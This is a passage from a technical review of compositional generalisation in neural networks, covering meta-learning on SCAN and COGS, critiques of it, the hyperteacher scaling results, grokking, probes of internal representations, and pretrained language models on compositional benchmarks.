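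The shuffling also requires knowing which words are interchangeable, which is part of the knowledge that Gordon and colleagues built into their equivariant network. For COGS, Lake and Baroni shuffled 406 common nouns among themselves, and did the same for 103 proper nouns and two classes of verb. They also added a rule that occasionally replaced a common noun and its article with a proper noun, because COGS tests that substitution. They needed less prior knowledge than Gordon and colleagues did, since they never specified which output symbol goes with which word.

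The error rate was 100% on SCAN's longer outputs and on the three structural kinds of generalisation in COGS. Shuffling words gives no practice with either, because every shuffled sentence keeps the length and structure of a training sentence. Lake and Baroni suggest that suitable episodes could teach productivity, since the network got 77.8% of the longer queries right in the invented language. But those outputs were longer only than the study examples. The network had written answers of up to eight circles during training, and the test queries need at most six.

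The method also works outside language. In *Compositional-ARC*, Mondorf, Zhou and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer with 5.7 million parameters on puzzles about coloured shapes in a grid. In one episode, a certain shape might signal a rotation, a certain colour a move to the right, and a certain neighbouring object an extension to the left. The study examples show each signal alone and in pairs, and the query combines all three. The test queries combined three transformations that had never occurred together in a training query. The transformer generalised to these combinations and clearly outperformed the general-purpose models o3-mini, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash.

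### New queries for the same network

Lake and Baroni tested their network on ten queries. Goodale and Mascarenhas took the most accurate version, which was the best of the runs trained only on correct answers. They kept the grammar and study examples but generated 100 new query strings, and tried each string with every assignment of words to colours. The network answered 51 of the strings correctly under every assignment, 24 under only some, and 25 under none.

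Goodale and Mascarenhas closely examined one string that would read "dax zup gazzer kiki gazzer wif" in the vocabulary above. The right answer is GREEN GREEN GREEN YELLOW GREEN YELLOW. The network gave the equivalent answer for 46% of assignments, and for 64% when they shuffled the order of the study examples, as Lake had suggested. Yet it had succeeded on "gazzer zup gazzer kiki gazzer wif", which differs by one word. They compare this to a person who understands "Ann introduced Bill to Claire" but not the same sentence with other names.

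The comparison is a little unfair, because the original query is easier. All its colour words are the same, so the answer is six green circles whether "zup" or "kiki" applies first. On the new string, about a quarter of the network's answers fit the other order. Counting those as correct raises its accuracy to 70%, or 86% with shuffled examples, but the remaining answers are wrong under either order.

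Accuracy also depended on which colour the held-out word stood for. With the study examples in their original order, it was 62% for green and 16% for yellow. Shuffling the examples raised both figures, but accuracy for yellow remained far lower. The colours are arbitrary labels, so a network that had learned what "zup" does to any colour should do as well with yellow as with green.

Goodale and Mascarenhas then changed "wif" so that it repeated a colour a different number of times. Functions in the training grammars always returned between two and eight circles. The network could learn counts in that range, with accuracy falling as the count rose, but it failed on one and nine. It failed even when the query was one of the study examples and it only had to copy the answer.

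The failure on nine may be the familiar problem with length, since the network had never written nine circles, but that can't explain the failure on one. Goodale and Mascarenhas also trained a new network on shorter and longer functions but none of length four, and it could not reliably learn to repeat a colour four times. The problem with length can't explain this either. This is their most damaging result, because a learner with a general notion of repetition should fill such a gap easily.

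This seems to conflict with a test in which Lake and Baroni's networks were over 99% accurate on 26 functions that had never occurred in training. But all 26 had the maximum length of eight, as did other functions in the training grammars. The network can evidently learn a new function of a familiar length, but has trouble when the length is new.

In *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy*, Woydt, Wüst and colleagues (2025) examined how much the validation grammars differed from the training grammars. Of the 200 grammars that Lake and Baroni held out, 179 used a set of three functions that also occurred together in training, ignoring names and colours. A network could therefore score well by recognising a known set of functions and working out which word names each one. The test with 26 new functions is evidence that this does not fully explain the results, since the network could not have recognised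 those functions.

Woydt and colleagues also ran every query ten times and found three episodes where the network succeeded in only 41%, 52% and 54% of attempts. In the worst episode, "fep" doubles what comes before it and "gazzer" triples it, but the network often tripled for "fep" too. The only study example with "fep" also contained "gazzer", so the evidence was limited, but it was enough to rule out the two words having the same meaning. The version they tested appears to be the one trained to reproduce human errors. If so, a success rate of about 80% would be normal, and only the shortfall below that counts against the network.

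Woydt and colleagues would excuse an error that a learner makes consistently. If a string has two possible groupings and the network always picks the unintended one, it is at least following a rule. In another episode, the network mostly grouped the words in its own stable way but made exceptions for particular colours. They attribute this inconsistency to the network answering in a single pass, without checking a guessed rule against the study examples, and argue that training should make such checking possible and necessary.

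### Which limits were already conceded

Lake and Baroni said that their network does not automatically handle forms of generalisation it has not practised. They said meta-learning works when a new episode resembles the training episodes, even if its queries go beyond its study examples. They added that the network cannot produce output symbols that were absent from its training, and that they had not tested it on the full complexity of natural language. Goodale and Mascarenhas note that some other forms of meta-learning keep adjusting the weights at test time, so they can learn entirely new words.

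That concession covers the failures on one and nine repetitions, but not the 25 strings that the network never answered correctly, because these use the same grammar, words and study examples as the queries on which it was perfect. Goodale and Mascarenhas did not give the new strings to people. They strongly suspect that people would do better, and they say it is up to the method's defenders to test this. Since people missed about a fifth of the original queries, the size of the gap between people and the network is unknown.

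The closest thing to a published reply is Irie and Lake's *Overcoming classic challenges for artificial neural networks by providing incentives and practice* (2024), which restates the case for the method but does not address the individual failures. They argue that ordinary networks fail at composition because their training does not reward it, and that earlier tests therefore underestimated what networks can do. They concede that meta-learned networks, like other neural networks, still perform poorly outside their training distribution, and that someone usually has to design the episodes by hand.

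### Does correct behaviour explain systematicity?

Goodale and Mascarenhas also object that the 2023 paper gives no reason why such a network has to be systematic. Even a perfect score on all 100 strings would not answer this. Lake and Baroni themselves say that not every training run succeeds, which supports the objection.

A defender could answer that practice is the reason. When the meanings of words change in every episode, a network that can use "dax" with a function but not "fep" will keep making errors, and training will push it towards treating them alike. This explains why the abilities tend to occur together, which a lookup table can't explain. But it predicts systematicity only within the range of the practice, so the gap at four repetitions is to be expected. Fodor and Pylyshyn thought human systematicity has no such gaps. Lake and Baroni suggest it too may owe something to practice,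 because pre-school children can compose functions in ways that infants apparently cannot, though maturation could also produce that change.

Another part of the objection is that behaviour is weak evidence about representations. Tang, Lake and Jazayeri (2025), in *An explainable transformer circuit for compositional generalization*, addressed this by studying the internals of a small transformer that performs this kind of in-context composition. They identified the circuit (the set of connected components) responsible, disabled parts of it to confirm that the network depends on them, and described its operation as something like a program. They could then edit the network's activations to change its answers in predictable ways. This explains how one trained network composes, and is much better evidence of representational systematicity than accuracy is, but it doesn't show whether training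 has to produce such a circuit.

### Is the practice a built-in prior?

Lake and Baroni stress that they used a common architecture without symbolic machinery or hand-designed inductive biases. This is an accurate description of the architecture, but whether the network counts as a standard model depends on how one classifies the training episodes. If they are simply more data, as describing the method as pretraining suggests, the network might count as standard.

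As a check, Lake and Baroni trained the same kind of transformer on all the instructions and answers from the episodes, but without showing the study examples alongside each query, and then trained it further on the 14 test examples. Its accuracy stayed at zero. This was expected because the data are contradictory without the study examples, with "dax" meaning red in one place and blue in another. But the result shows that the benefit comes from how the data are arranged, not from their quantity or variety.

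That arrangement is designed to favour composition. The designers decide which words are interchangeable, randomise their meanings so that memorising them is useless, and reward the network for using a word in combinations that the study examples leave out. Under the definition adopted at the start, this is a built-in prior in the training procedure. The 0.22% error on "jump" is therefore evidence that a standard transformer's architecture does not prevent lexical generalisation, and that gradual weight adjustment can achieve it when training encourages it. The result is not evidence that ordinary training provides that encouragement.

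### In-context learning without a designed grammar

A milder form of the method does not use knowledge of the grammar. In *Towards Understanding the Relationship between In-context Learning and Compositional Generalization*, Han and Padó (2024) joined up to 50 unmodified training examples from a dataset, in random order, into one sequence. They trained a decoder-only transformer from scratch to predict each answer from its question and the preceding examples. For SCAN, they also tried shuffling the output symbols between sequences to discourage memorising. At test time, the network received randomly selected training examples before each test question.

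| Test | Ordinary training | Random sequences | Random sequences, shuffled outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCAN, maximum divergence, split 1 | 21.8% | 60.4% | 71.2% |
| SCAN, maximum divergence, split 2 | 25.6% | 53.3% | 74.8% |
| SCAN, maximum divergence, split 3 | 19.7% | 50.7% | 38.7% |
| COGS | 51.9% | 75.7% | not tested |
| GeoQuery | 37.4% | 40.8% | not tested |

The gains on SCAN are large for a method that uses little knowledge of the task. The scores cannot be compared with earlier SCAN scores, because Han and Padó shortened the outputs, writing "LOOK * 2" for two looks. With that notation, an ordinary encoder-decoder transformer already reached 41.7% on the first split, compared with a published figure of 0.4%.

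If the network learns from the examples in its input, more examples should help. They did on SCAN, but on COGS most of the networks showed no clear trend. Han and Padó think that these networks had partly memorised the data, since a few random sentences from a large vocabulary seldom help with the next one. The improvement on COGS may therefore come from some other effect of training on long sequences. The ordinary transformer of Csordás and colleagues also did better on COGS, at about 80%.

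Han and Padó chose this training hoping to improve composition, which makes it a borderline case of a built-in prior. Similar training can also occur unintentionally. Irie and Lake point out that ordinary text often introduces a new term and then reuses it in new combinations, so predicting the next word gives a model some practice in composing. That practice isn't necessarily enough, since GPT-4 answered at most 58% of the queries correctly when Lake and Baroni tested it on their task in 2023.

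How many tasks such practice requires is easier to study in arithmetic. He, Doshi and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to grok*, trained transformers on tasks of the form

z = ax + by mod p

where "mod p" means keeping only the remainder after division by p. Each task has its own a and b, which the network has to infer from examples in its input. With few training tasks, the networks generalised only within the tasks they had practised. With more, they also solved tasks with values of a and b that He and colleagues had held back. This took at least two transformer layers, and in deeper networks the ability appeared during training and later faded, so the researchers had to stop early to keep it.

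## Do larger networks and wider training coverage bring systematic generalisation?

In the arithmetic experiments, training on more tasks helped transformers solve new ones. Redhardt, Akram and Schug (2025), in *Scaling can lead to compositional generalization*, asked how far this effect of scale extends. They trained ordinary networks on some of the tasks that can be built from a fixed set of parts and tested them on the rest, varying both the number of training tasks and network size. Most of their networks were multilayer perceptrons, feedforward networks in which every unit connects to all the units in the next layer. These do not handle sequences, but every transformer layer contains a small one.

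### Tasks built from modules

A task family has M modules, and each task combines up to K of them. There are 560 ways to choose three modules out of 16 and 906,192 ways to choose six out of 32, so as M and K grow, the family soon has more tasks than a network could be trained on. A vector z describes each task. It has one entry per module, which is zero if the task does not use that module. A composition operator C turns z into a function from inputs to outputs.

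Redhardt and colleagues place two conditions on C. First, different vectors must give different functions, so that every module in a task matters. Second, the length of the shortest program that computes C must not grow exponentially with K, which excludes families in which every combination has its own unrelated meaning, as an idiom does.

Their main task family is the "hyperteacher":

C(z)(x) = Ω ReLU( Σₖ zₖ Θₖ x )

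- x is the input, a list of 16 numbers between −1 and 1.
- Θₖ is module k, a fixed 16-by-16 grid of random weights.
- zₖ is the strength of module k in this task, between 0.5 and 1. The sum covers only the modules that the task uses.
- ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero.
- Ω is another fixed grid of weights, the same for every task, which turns the result into 16 output numbers.

Each module also adds a constant, which the formula leaves out. The name comes from "hypernetwork", a network that produces the weights of another network. Here the hypernetwork is the teacher, meaning that it supplies the correct answers.

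A task that uses module 2 at strength 0.5 and module 5 at strength 1 has the answer Ω ReLU((0.5Θ₂ + Θ₅)x). The network is given x and a description of the task, but not the modules. If modules 2 and 5 appeared only in separate training tasks, the network must infer their combined effect. Adding the separate answers for the two modules would not be enough, because a negative number from one module can cancel a positive number from the other before ReLU applies.

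### More tasks and larger networks

Redhardt and colleagues measured performance on held-out tasks by R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average. Performance improved with the number of training tasks, both when they enlarged the task family by adding modules or allowing longer combinations and when they held out a smaller share of its tasks. Larger families required more training tasks to reach an R² of 0.95, but this number grew much more slowly than the total number of tasks.

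Larger networks also did better on held-out tasks when there were enough training tasks, even though a larger network has more room to memorise. Patel and colleagues had found the opposite on SCAN, where larger transformers overfitted. The amount of data probably explains much of the difference. The SCAN networks trained repeatedly on a small, fixed set of commands, whereas Redhardt's networks received freshly drawn inputs throughout training.

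How the task was described made little difference. With 16 modules in combinations of up to three, held-out R² was at least 0.95 for all six kinds of description, including an English instruction ("Use module A and module B") and a set of solved examples, though some descriptions required a larger network. In a second task family, perceptrons chose actions in a grid world where the modules were preferences that determined the rewards. On held-out combinations, they chose correctly in 92% of cases with a simple description and in 82% to 84% with a scrambled one.

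Redhardt and colleagues also trained a four-layer decoder-only transformer on the hyperteacher, varying only the training tasks. Like the perceptrons, the transformer improved with more tasks, but it needed fewer of them. They studied the effects of network size, task descriptions and the choice of training combinations only in perceptrons, so their results do not show that larger transformers generalise better.

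### Why a small solution exists

A theorem in the same paper shows that a perceptron can compute the hyperteacher without storing every task. For any number of modules M and any permitted error ε, there is a perceptron with on the order of

1/√ε + M

neurons whose outputs are never off by more than ε. The theorem assumes that the weights in the modules are bounded and that the sizes of the input and output stay fixed. The construction works as follows:

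1. The first layer adds up the weights of the active modules, each multiplied by its strength. The number of neurons this takes is proportional to M.
2. The next layers multiply the combined weights by the input x. ReLU units cannot multiply directly, but ab = ((a + b)² − (a − b)²)/4, so it is enough to be able to square a number.
3. A chain of n straight segments approximates the curve of squares between 0 and 1 with an error of at most 1/(4n²). The number of segments needed is therefore proportional to 1/√ε.
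4. The last layers add up the products and apply ReLU and Ω.

For squaring, making the error 100 times smaller takes about ten times as many neurons, and doubling the number of modules at most doubles the M term. A network that memorised each task separately would need capacity that grows exponentially with K. For a large family of tasks, the compositional solution is therefore far smaller than the memorised one. Redhardt and colleagues suggest that their networks learned the compositional solution for this reason, since ordinary training often favours simple solutions.

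The theorem does not cover training. Someone who knows the modules can write down the weights, but training starts from random weights and uses only the answers to some of the tasks. Many other settings of the weights fit those answers, and the theorem does not show that training will avoid them. The trained networks may not use the solution in the proof. Redhardt and colleagues say it is an open question when training is guaranteed to find a solution that generalises.

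Work on network structure suggests that such conditions may be hard to meet. Do, Shah and colleagues (2026) found in *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime* that training produced compositional internal structure only within a narrow range of depths and connection patterns. Outside that range, training still converged, but on solutions they call fractured.

### Which combinations the training data must cover

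Scaling does not help if the training tasks are consistent with more than one answer. Redhardt and colleagues describe two requirements for the hyperteacher. Compositional support means that every module appears in at least one training task. Connected support means that a chain of training tasks, each sharing a module with the next, links any two training tasks.

Suppose there are four modules, A to D, and each task combines two. Training on A+B and C+D covers every module, but the two tasks share no module, so the support is disconnected. Adding B+C connects them because it shares B with the first task and C with the second.

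A small hyperteacher shows why this matters. Let x be a single number, and let Ω sum the two hidden units. Modules A and B have weight 1, and C and D have weight −1. In teacher 1, all four modules feed the first hidden unit. In teacher 2, A and B feed the first unit, and C and D feed the second.

| Task | Teacher 1 | Teacher 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A+B | ReLU(2x) | ReLU(2x) |
| C+D | ReLU(−2x) | ReLU(−2x) |
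| B+C | 0 | ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) |
| A+C | 0 | ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) |

The teachers agree on A+B and C+D for every x, so no learner trained only on those tasks can tell which teacher it has, whatever its size or architecture. They disagree on A+C, where teacher 1 gives 0 and teacher 2 gives 3 when x is 3. Training on B+C as well would reveal which teacher is correct.

In experiments with perceptrons, performance dropped when one module never appeared in training and when the modules fell into two separate groups. It did not drop when a few popular modules appeared in most training tasks, but it fell noticeably when some modules were rare and most of these appeared in only one training task. This training set still included every module and did not split them into separate groups, so meeting these two requirements is not sufficient for ordinary training to succeed. Redhardt and colleagues suggest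 that a network can easily memorise what a module does in its few appearances. This agrees with the poor results on SCAN when most of the added verbs had a single composed example.

Of SCAN's two best-known splits, only one meets these requirements, even when they are applied loosely. In the "jump" split, the training command "jump" shares no word with any other training command, so the support is disconnected. A learner could not succeed on this split if each verb might behave in its own way, as hyperteacher modules do. Networks trained on a hundred verbs can succeed because SCAN's verbs all behave alike. The "around right" split meets both requirements, since "walk around left" and "walk right" share a word, but recurrent networks still failed on it.

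### When each operation works on the result of the last

The hyperteacher adds its modules together, so their order does not matter. Pruthi and colleagues instead applied each operation to the result of the one before, to find out how much small transformers rely on functions that appeared in training.

Their cleanest test uses six random substitution tables, each of which replaces every letter with a different one. In this dataset, no two sequences of tables compute the same function. The transformers trained on 80% of the sequences of a given length and were tested on the rest. Those trained only on final answers scored 0% at every length from two to six. At length six, the training set contained 576 of the 720 possible orders, so a lack of coverage can hardly explain the failure. Larger transformers, with twelve layers instead of three, showed the same pattern. Transformers that also learned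 to write out each intermediate result were nearly perfect.

Pruthi and colleagues then added an operation that does nothing, and the transformers trained on final answers became nearly perfect too. The resulting seven operations have 5,040 possible orders, but these compute only 720 different functions, because the position of the operation that does nothing doesn't affect the result. Most test sequences therefore have an equivalent in the training data.

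In a second dataset, which used string operations such as sorting, they controlled how many test sequences had such an equivalent:

| Test sequences with an equivalent in training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.4% |
| 20% | 6.2% |
| 50% | 10.0% |
| 70% | 44.9% |
| 100% | 78.2% |

Here two sequences counted as equivalent if they gave the same output for at least 1% of input strings. When the researchers raised this threshold to 95%, accuracy on test sequences with supposedly no equivalents in training was 84%. Many pairs that agreed on most inputs no longer counted as equivalent, so one sequence could be in the training set and the other in the test set. A benchmark that checks only for exact duplicates can therefore greatly overstate how well a model composes.

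Exact overlap cannot explain the success on the hyperteacher, because the first condition on C makes every task a different function. Similar tasks may still have helped, since the hyperteacher mixes its modules smoothly. How the parts combine probably matters too. The hyperteacher needs only one weighted sum however many modules a task uses, while a chain needs another step for each operation. The perceptron results are therefore weak evidence about chains.

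Coverage affected the string tasks as well. For each position in the sequence, Pruthi and colleagues compared how often each operation appeared there in training and in the test:

D = (1/k) Σⱼ Σᵢ qⱼ(i) log( qⱼ(i) / pⱼ(i) )

Here k is the number of positions, and pⱼ(i) and qⱼ(i) are the shares of training and test sequences with operation i in position j. D is zero when the shares match and grows when test sequences have operations in positions where they were rare in training. Accuracy fell steadily as D rose, even for the transformers that wrote out intermediate results. These transformers also did much worse when the number of operations was far from the number in training. On the dataset with many equivalent sequences, they sometimes reached the right final answer through wrong intermediate steps.

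### Training for much longer

A network sometimes starts to generalise long after it has fitted its training data perfectly, an effect called grokking. He, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied this effect in *Is Grokking Worthwhile?*, using questions that join two facts. For example, a network may have learned that Barack's wife is Michelle and that Michelle was born in 1964, but fail to answer when Barack's wife was born.

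They attribute this failure to the way ordinary transformers store facts. The early layers look up "Michelle", but the later layers have not learned to look up Michelle's birth year from that result. The Universal Transformer shares its layers, so every stored fact is available at every layer. The same problem might also explain the zero scores on substitution tables, but nobody has tested this.

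He and colleagues used a transformer with shared layers and an artificial world of 40,000 facts. The training data included every fact on its own but left 2,000 of them out of every two-step question. The network fitted the training data after about 100,000 training steps. Over the next 200,000, its middle layers began to represent the correct entity linking the two parts of test questions about the held-back facts. Accuracy on those questions levelled off only after a million training steps.

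Wider training coverage removed most of the delay before the network generalised. When each held-back fact also appeared in training questions with familiar facts, as both the first and the second step, the network succeeded within 300,000 training steps and again identified the linking entity as an intermediate step. This is an easier test because each fact has already appeared in the positions it will occupy, so it requires only weak systematicity on Hadley's scale. The result does show that long training can partly make up for missing combinations, though it takes considerable computation.

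In another version, the added questions used held-back facts only in the second step. Accuracy again rose late, as in grokking, but the middle layers did not represent the linking entity. The two networks had similar accuracy on the original test, but they behaved differently when He and colleagues taught them 2,000 new facts. The network that represented linking entities could immediately use a new fact in the first step of a question, though not in the second. The other network memorised the new facts but could not combine them with old ones.

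All of these results come from transformers with shared layers, and sharing layers is close to building in a prior. According to He and colleagues, ordinary transformers appear unable to generalise in this way even after very long training. Grokking may also be uncommon outside such tasks. *Scalable Evaluation and Neural Models for Compositional Generalization* (2025) describes networks trained for up to 240 times as many steps on three sets of images. The networks fitted the training images perfectly but never began to handle new combinations.

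### What successful networks contain

Redhardt's team used a linear decoder to predict the strength of each module in a task from a weighted sum of their perceptrons' hidden-unit activations. They fitted the decoder on training tasks and tested it on held-out ones. For comparison, they also tried to decode the modules directly from the task description. All values in the table are R².

| Task description | Decoding from the description | Decoding from hidden units | Held-out performance |
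|---|---|---|---|
| Module strengths | 1.00 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| Rotated module strengths | 1.00 | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| English instruction | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Scrambled by an invertible network | 0.56 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| Shuffled intervals | 0.73 | 0.96 | 0.98 |
| Solved examples | −0.23 | 0.90 | 0.97 |

The last three descriptions do not reveal the modules in a simple form, but the hidden units do, so the networks had learned to identify the parts of the task. In networks that generalised poorly, the deeper layers had lost much of the information about module strengths, even when the networks received those strengths directly. Across perceptrons of different sizes and with different amounts of training, decoding accuracy closely tracked held-out performance.

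Redhardt and colleagues found a weaker relationship in four image generators, using prompts of 27 kinds, such as "A panda with melon as eyes wearing a Hawaiian shirt". Decoding accuracy accounted for 49% to 76% of the variation in how often a generator produced the right picture. Some of this relationship may arise because a difficult kind of prompt could lower both measures.

They also proved that if a network is right with probability above 1 − δ, and different tasks give sufficiently different answers, then some decoder can recover z from the task description the network receives with probability at least 1 − √δ. At 99% accuracy, that is at least 90%. The theorem allows any kind of decoder and does not cover the network's hidden units, so it does not explain the linear code that experiments found inside the perceptrons.

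Decoding information from a network also cannot show that the network uses it, and Vegner and colleagues find this gap in many studies of this kind. *Distinct Computations Emerge From Compositional Curricula in In-Context Learning* (2025) adds a test of whether the network uses the information. One group of transformers received examples of two subtasks in their input before examples of the combined task, while a second group received only examples of the combined task. The researchers could decode the intermediate results from the first group, mainly from layers before the last, but not from the second. When they supplied examples of the wrong subtasks, the first group failed on the combined task, so it had been relying on the subtask examples.

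### Measuring whether the parts predict the whole

A homomorphism is a mapping that preserves the way things combine. If Φ maps phrases to a network's internal vectors, then Φ("jump twice") should follow from Φ("jump") by an operation that also works for "walk" and "look". An and Du (2026), in *Representational Homomorphism Predicts and Improves Compositional Generalization In Transformer Language Model*, turned this into a measure called homomorphism error:

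error = average of d( Φ(m(e)), Tₘ(Φ(e)) )

Here e is a phrase such as "jump", m is a modifier such as "twice", Tₘ is an operation they fit for that modifier, and d is the mean squared difference. They trained small transformers on short commands from a SCAN-like language and tested them on commands with five to twelve verbs.

Adding up to 15 meaningless words to the training commands lowered average accuracy from about 47% to 42% and raised the error for modifiers from 0.002 to 0.012. A curve relating the two measures had an R² of 0.73. Going from one layer to ten barely changed either measure. Training on commands with only one verb gave worse results than training on commands with two, as expected, since the network had never seen a word that joins two commands. An and Du then penalised the error during training, which reduced it and slightly but significantly improved accuracy, though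 such a penalty is itself a built-in prior.

The measure has a serious weakness, because its vector for "jump twice" is the average of the vectors at "jump" and at "twice". In the training penalty, Tₘ receives both vectors, so it could compute their average exactly whether or not the network had learned what "twice" means. The modest gain in accuracy may therefore have come from some other effect of the penalty. The correlation is also limited evidence, because the meaningless words could have raised the error and lowered accuracy independently.

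### Compositional representations without compositional behaviour

McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, tested whether networks develop tensor product representations, Smolensky's scheme for binding fillers to roles, without anyone designing them to. They trained feedforward, recurrent and transformer networks on tasks such as copying and reversing lists of letters. They then fitted the formula

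W( Σᵢ fᵢ⊗rᵢ ) + b

to each network's internal vectors. Here fᵢ stands for a letter, rᵢ for its position, and W and b stretch, rotate and shift the result. When they replaced the network's own vectors with those from the formula, its output hardly changed. They found similar structure in seven large language models.

The formula could fit well even if the network used a separate code for every pairing of letter and position. McCoy and colleagues therefore left some pairings out when they fitted the formula, such as C in third place, and tested whether it could predict the network's vectors for lists that contained them. If each pairing had its own code, the formula could at best identify the missing letters and put them in a random order, which for three letters would be right one time in six. It did much better in nearly every case. Among the small networks, the exception was a transformer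 trained to interleave letters. This is strong evidence that the networks represent letters and positions as reusable parts.

The networks had been trained on examples with C in third place, and only the formula lacked them, so this result is not evidence that the networks generalise to new pairings. McCoy and colleagues suggest that a network may build regular representations only for combinations that appeared in its training, which would reconcile their findings with the failures on SCAN and COGS. They illustrate this with word2vec, an early system that learned one vector per word from text. Its vector for "king", minus "man" plus "woman", came out close to "queen". If "queen" had been missing from the text, its vector would have stayed arbitrary, however regular the others were.

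They present this as a thought experiment and have not tested it on more complex networks. It fits the isolated representation of "jump" in the first LSTMs, but fits the convolutional network less well, since that network interpreted most of the longer "jump" commands.

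## What do large pretrained language models show?

Pretraining gives a network a useful starting vector for almost every word it will later process. A language model first learns to predict missing or upcoming words in a very large collection of text, which contains "jump" in many sentences where "walk" or "run" would fit equally well. Researchers then either fine-tune the model, which means training it further on a smaller task such as SCAN, or put instructions and examples in a prompt without changing the model's weights.

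Large pretrained language models are usually ordinary transformers, and nobody designed their prediction task to favour composition, so they are close to standard models with far more data. But a compositional split only works if the experimenter knows what the model has seen, and nobody controls which combinations a trillion tokens of web text contain. Kim, Linzen and Smolensky (2022), in *Uncontrolled Lexical Exposure Leads to Overestimation of Compositional Generalization in Pretrained Models*, compare the problem to a classic test of children's grammar, in which a child sees one "wug", then two, and has to supply the plural. If the test used a real word such as "slug", the child might have remembered "slugs".

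Pretraining can also turn a test of structural generalisation into something closer to a test of lexical generalisation. In the COGS training data, prepositional phrases never modify subjects, but ordinary English is full of subjects like "the man on the phone". A pretrained model has already been trained on this structure, so it only has to fill it with other words and write the result in an unfamiliar notation. Restoring the original test would require finding and removing every such sentence from the pretraining text, which is often private or too large to inspect.

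### Pretraining against specialised architectures

Furrer, van Zee and colleagues (2020), in *Compositional Generalization in Semantic Parsing*, fine-tuned several sizes of the pretrained transformer T5, from 60 million to 11 billion parameters. They also trained the smallest version from random weights, which isolates the effect of pretraining. The table's last column gives results for Li and colleagues' network, which has two embeddings per word and was among the best specialised designs for SCAN.

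| Test | T5-small, no pretraining | T5-small | T5-base | T5-11B | Two embeddings per word |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCAN, "jump" | 1.4% | 84.1% | 99.5% | 98.3% | 98.8% |
| SCAN, "around right" | 5.3% | 31.8% | 33.2% | 49.2% | 83.2% |
| SCAN, longer outputs | 19.4% | 10.9% | 14.4% | 2.0% | 20.3% |
| SCAN, maximum divergence | 0.9% | 6.9% | 15.4% | 9.1% | 2.0% |
| CFQ, maximum divergence | 21.4% | 28.0% | 31.2% | 40.9% | 7.1% |

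Pretraining helped as much as the specialised architecture on the "jump" test. Furrer and colleagues suggest that pretraining gives similar words similar representations, so the network can treat "jump" like "walk" from the start. That would also explain why pretraining helped less when the test required new combinations of several words. It made results worse on longer outputs, and on CFQ it helped only at lengths that had appeared in training.

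The specialised network did well on the splits that had motivated its design and badly elsewhere. On CFQ it scored below every general-purpose network in the comparison. Because its design ties each output token to one input word, Furrer and colleagues had to add dummy tokens to the questions before the network could produce database queries.

Pretraining does more than teach a model the test words. Orhan (2021), in *Compositional generalization in semantic parsing with pretrained transformers*, found that models pretrained only on languages other than English, or only on computer code, also beat models trained from scratch on SCAN and COGS. Pretraining on protein sequences mostly made results worse. Code contains many English words, so the models pretrained on it may have benefited from seeing some of the test words.

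### Replacing the familiar words

Kim and colleagues measured the effect of pretraining exposure by replacing the held-back words in COGS. In one version, "hedgehog" became an invented string such as "bahufowu", which they confirmed was absent from T5's pretraining text. T5's tokenizer splits such a string into several familiar fragments. In the other version, each word became a single new token with a new embedding. They fine-tuned T5-base until it had learned every training example that contained the replacements.

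They also added a control that uses the new word in the same role as in training. If training contains "The bahufowu ate the cake", the control uses "The bahufowu ate the donut", while the lexical test moves the word to a new role, as in "The girl saw the bahufowu".

| Held-back words | All of COGS | Lexical tests | Control, familiar role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real English words | 83% | 96% | 97% |
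| Invented strings | 64–69% | 74–80% | 70–78% |
| New tokens, random embeddings | 32% | 37% | 79% |
| New tokens, average of existing embeddings | 6% | 7% | 38% |

Kim and colleagues conclude that earlier studies overestimated how well pretrained models compose. The invented strings are much weaker evidence for this than the new tokens. T5 did no better in the control, where "bahufowu" kept its old role, than when it moved to a new one, so the strings were hard to process, but using them in a new role added no further difficulty. When the new tokens had random embeddings, accuracy fell from 79% in the familiar role to 37% in a new one. The model was able to write these tokens, since about 97% of its answers to the lexical tests contained one.

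T5-small scored 75% on the new-token version without pretraining and 28% after full pretraining. A version pretrained on 100 million tokens scored 79%, so scores did not fall steadily with more pretraining. *The Validity of Evaluation Results* (2023) repeated the comparison and also found that unfamiliar words sharply lowered the scores of pretrained models but not those of models trained from scratch.

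*How Abstract Is Linguistic Generalization in Large Language Models?* (2023) reports that pretrained models taught a new noun in one sentence structure could usually place it correctly in others. The new word's embedding had moved towards those of existing words used in similar places. But the models seemed to rely more on word order than on grammatical structure. *Examining form-based linguistic productivity in people and large language models* (October 2026) points the same way, reporting that language models consistently did worse on passive sentences than on active ones, in clear contrast to people.

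Pretrained models have scored poorly on structural tests, even though exposure to similar sentences should have made the tests easy. On unmodified COGS, T5-base scored 5% on the structural items and three larger versions scored under 1%. The models had read many sentences with modified subjects, but this evidently did not teach them to write the formulas for such sentences. Kim and colleagues concluded in 2022 that pretraining alone had no known meaningful benefit for structural generalisation.

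### Larger models

Qiu, Shaw and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating the Impact of Model Scale for Compositional Generalization in Semantic Parsing*, tested whether larger models generalise better. They used T5 and PaLM, a decoder-only model with up to 540 billion parameters, on COGS, CFQ, questions about geography and requests to a calendar assistant. With ordinary fine-tuning, larger models did no better or did worse, except on CFQ. When they put solved examples in PaLM's prompt, accuracy rose with size, but the largest model was still usually less accurate than much smaller fine-tuned ones.

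The errors suggest that fine-tuning taught the larger models to stay close to their training examples. Given the request "Please schedule Tuesday morning meeting with my team", T5-small correctly looked up the members of the user's team, which required combining a calendar function with one from a company directory. T5-11B used only calendar functions and named the event "Team Meeting".

Qiu and colleagues found no such trend when they left all or most of the weights unchanged. With prompt tuning, which trains only a few extra input vectors, accuracy improved more with model size and was sometimes higher than with full fine-tuning. Patel and colleagues had seen a similar effect in their small SCAN transformer, which kept its general solution only when they froze the encoder and decoder. Fine-tuned models may therefore sometimes fail because they lose what they learned in pretraining.

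### Breaking a command into steps

Prompting produced the largest gains of 2022. Zhou, Schärli and colleagues (2022), in *Least-to-Most Prompting Enables Complex Reasoning in Large Language Models*, used a version of GPT-3 trained on code and changed none of its weights. For "look around right thrice and walk twice", the method works as follows:

1. A prompt with eight worked examples shows how to break a command into simpler ones. The model lists "look right", "look around right", "look around right thrice" and "walk twice".
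2. A second prompt gives 14 commands with explained translations, followed by "look right". The model translates it.
3. The answer joins the prompt, and the model uses it to translate "look around right" as four repetitions of a turn and a look.
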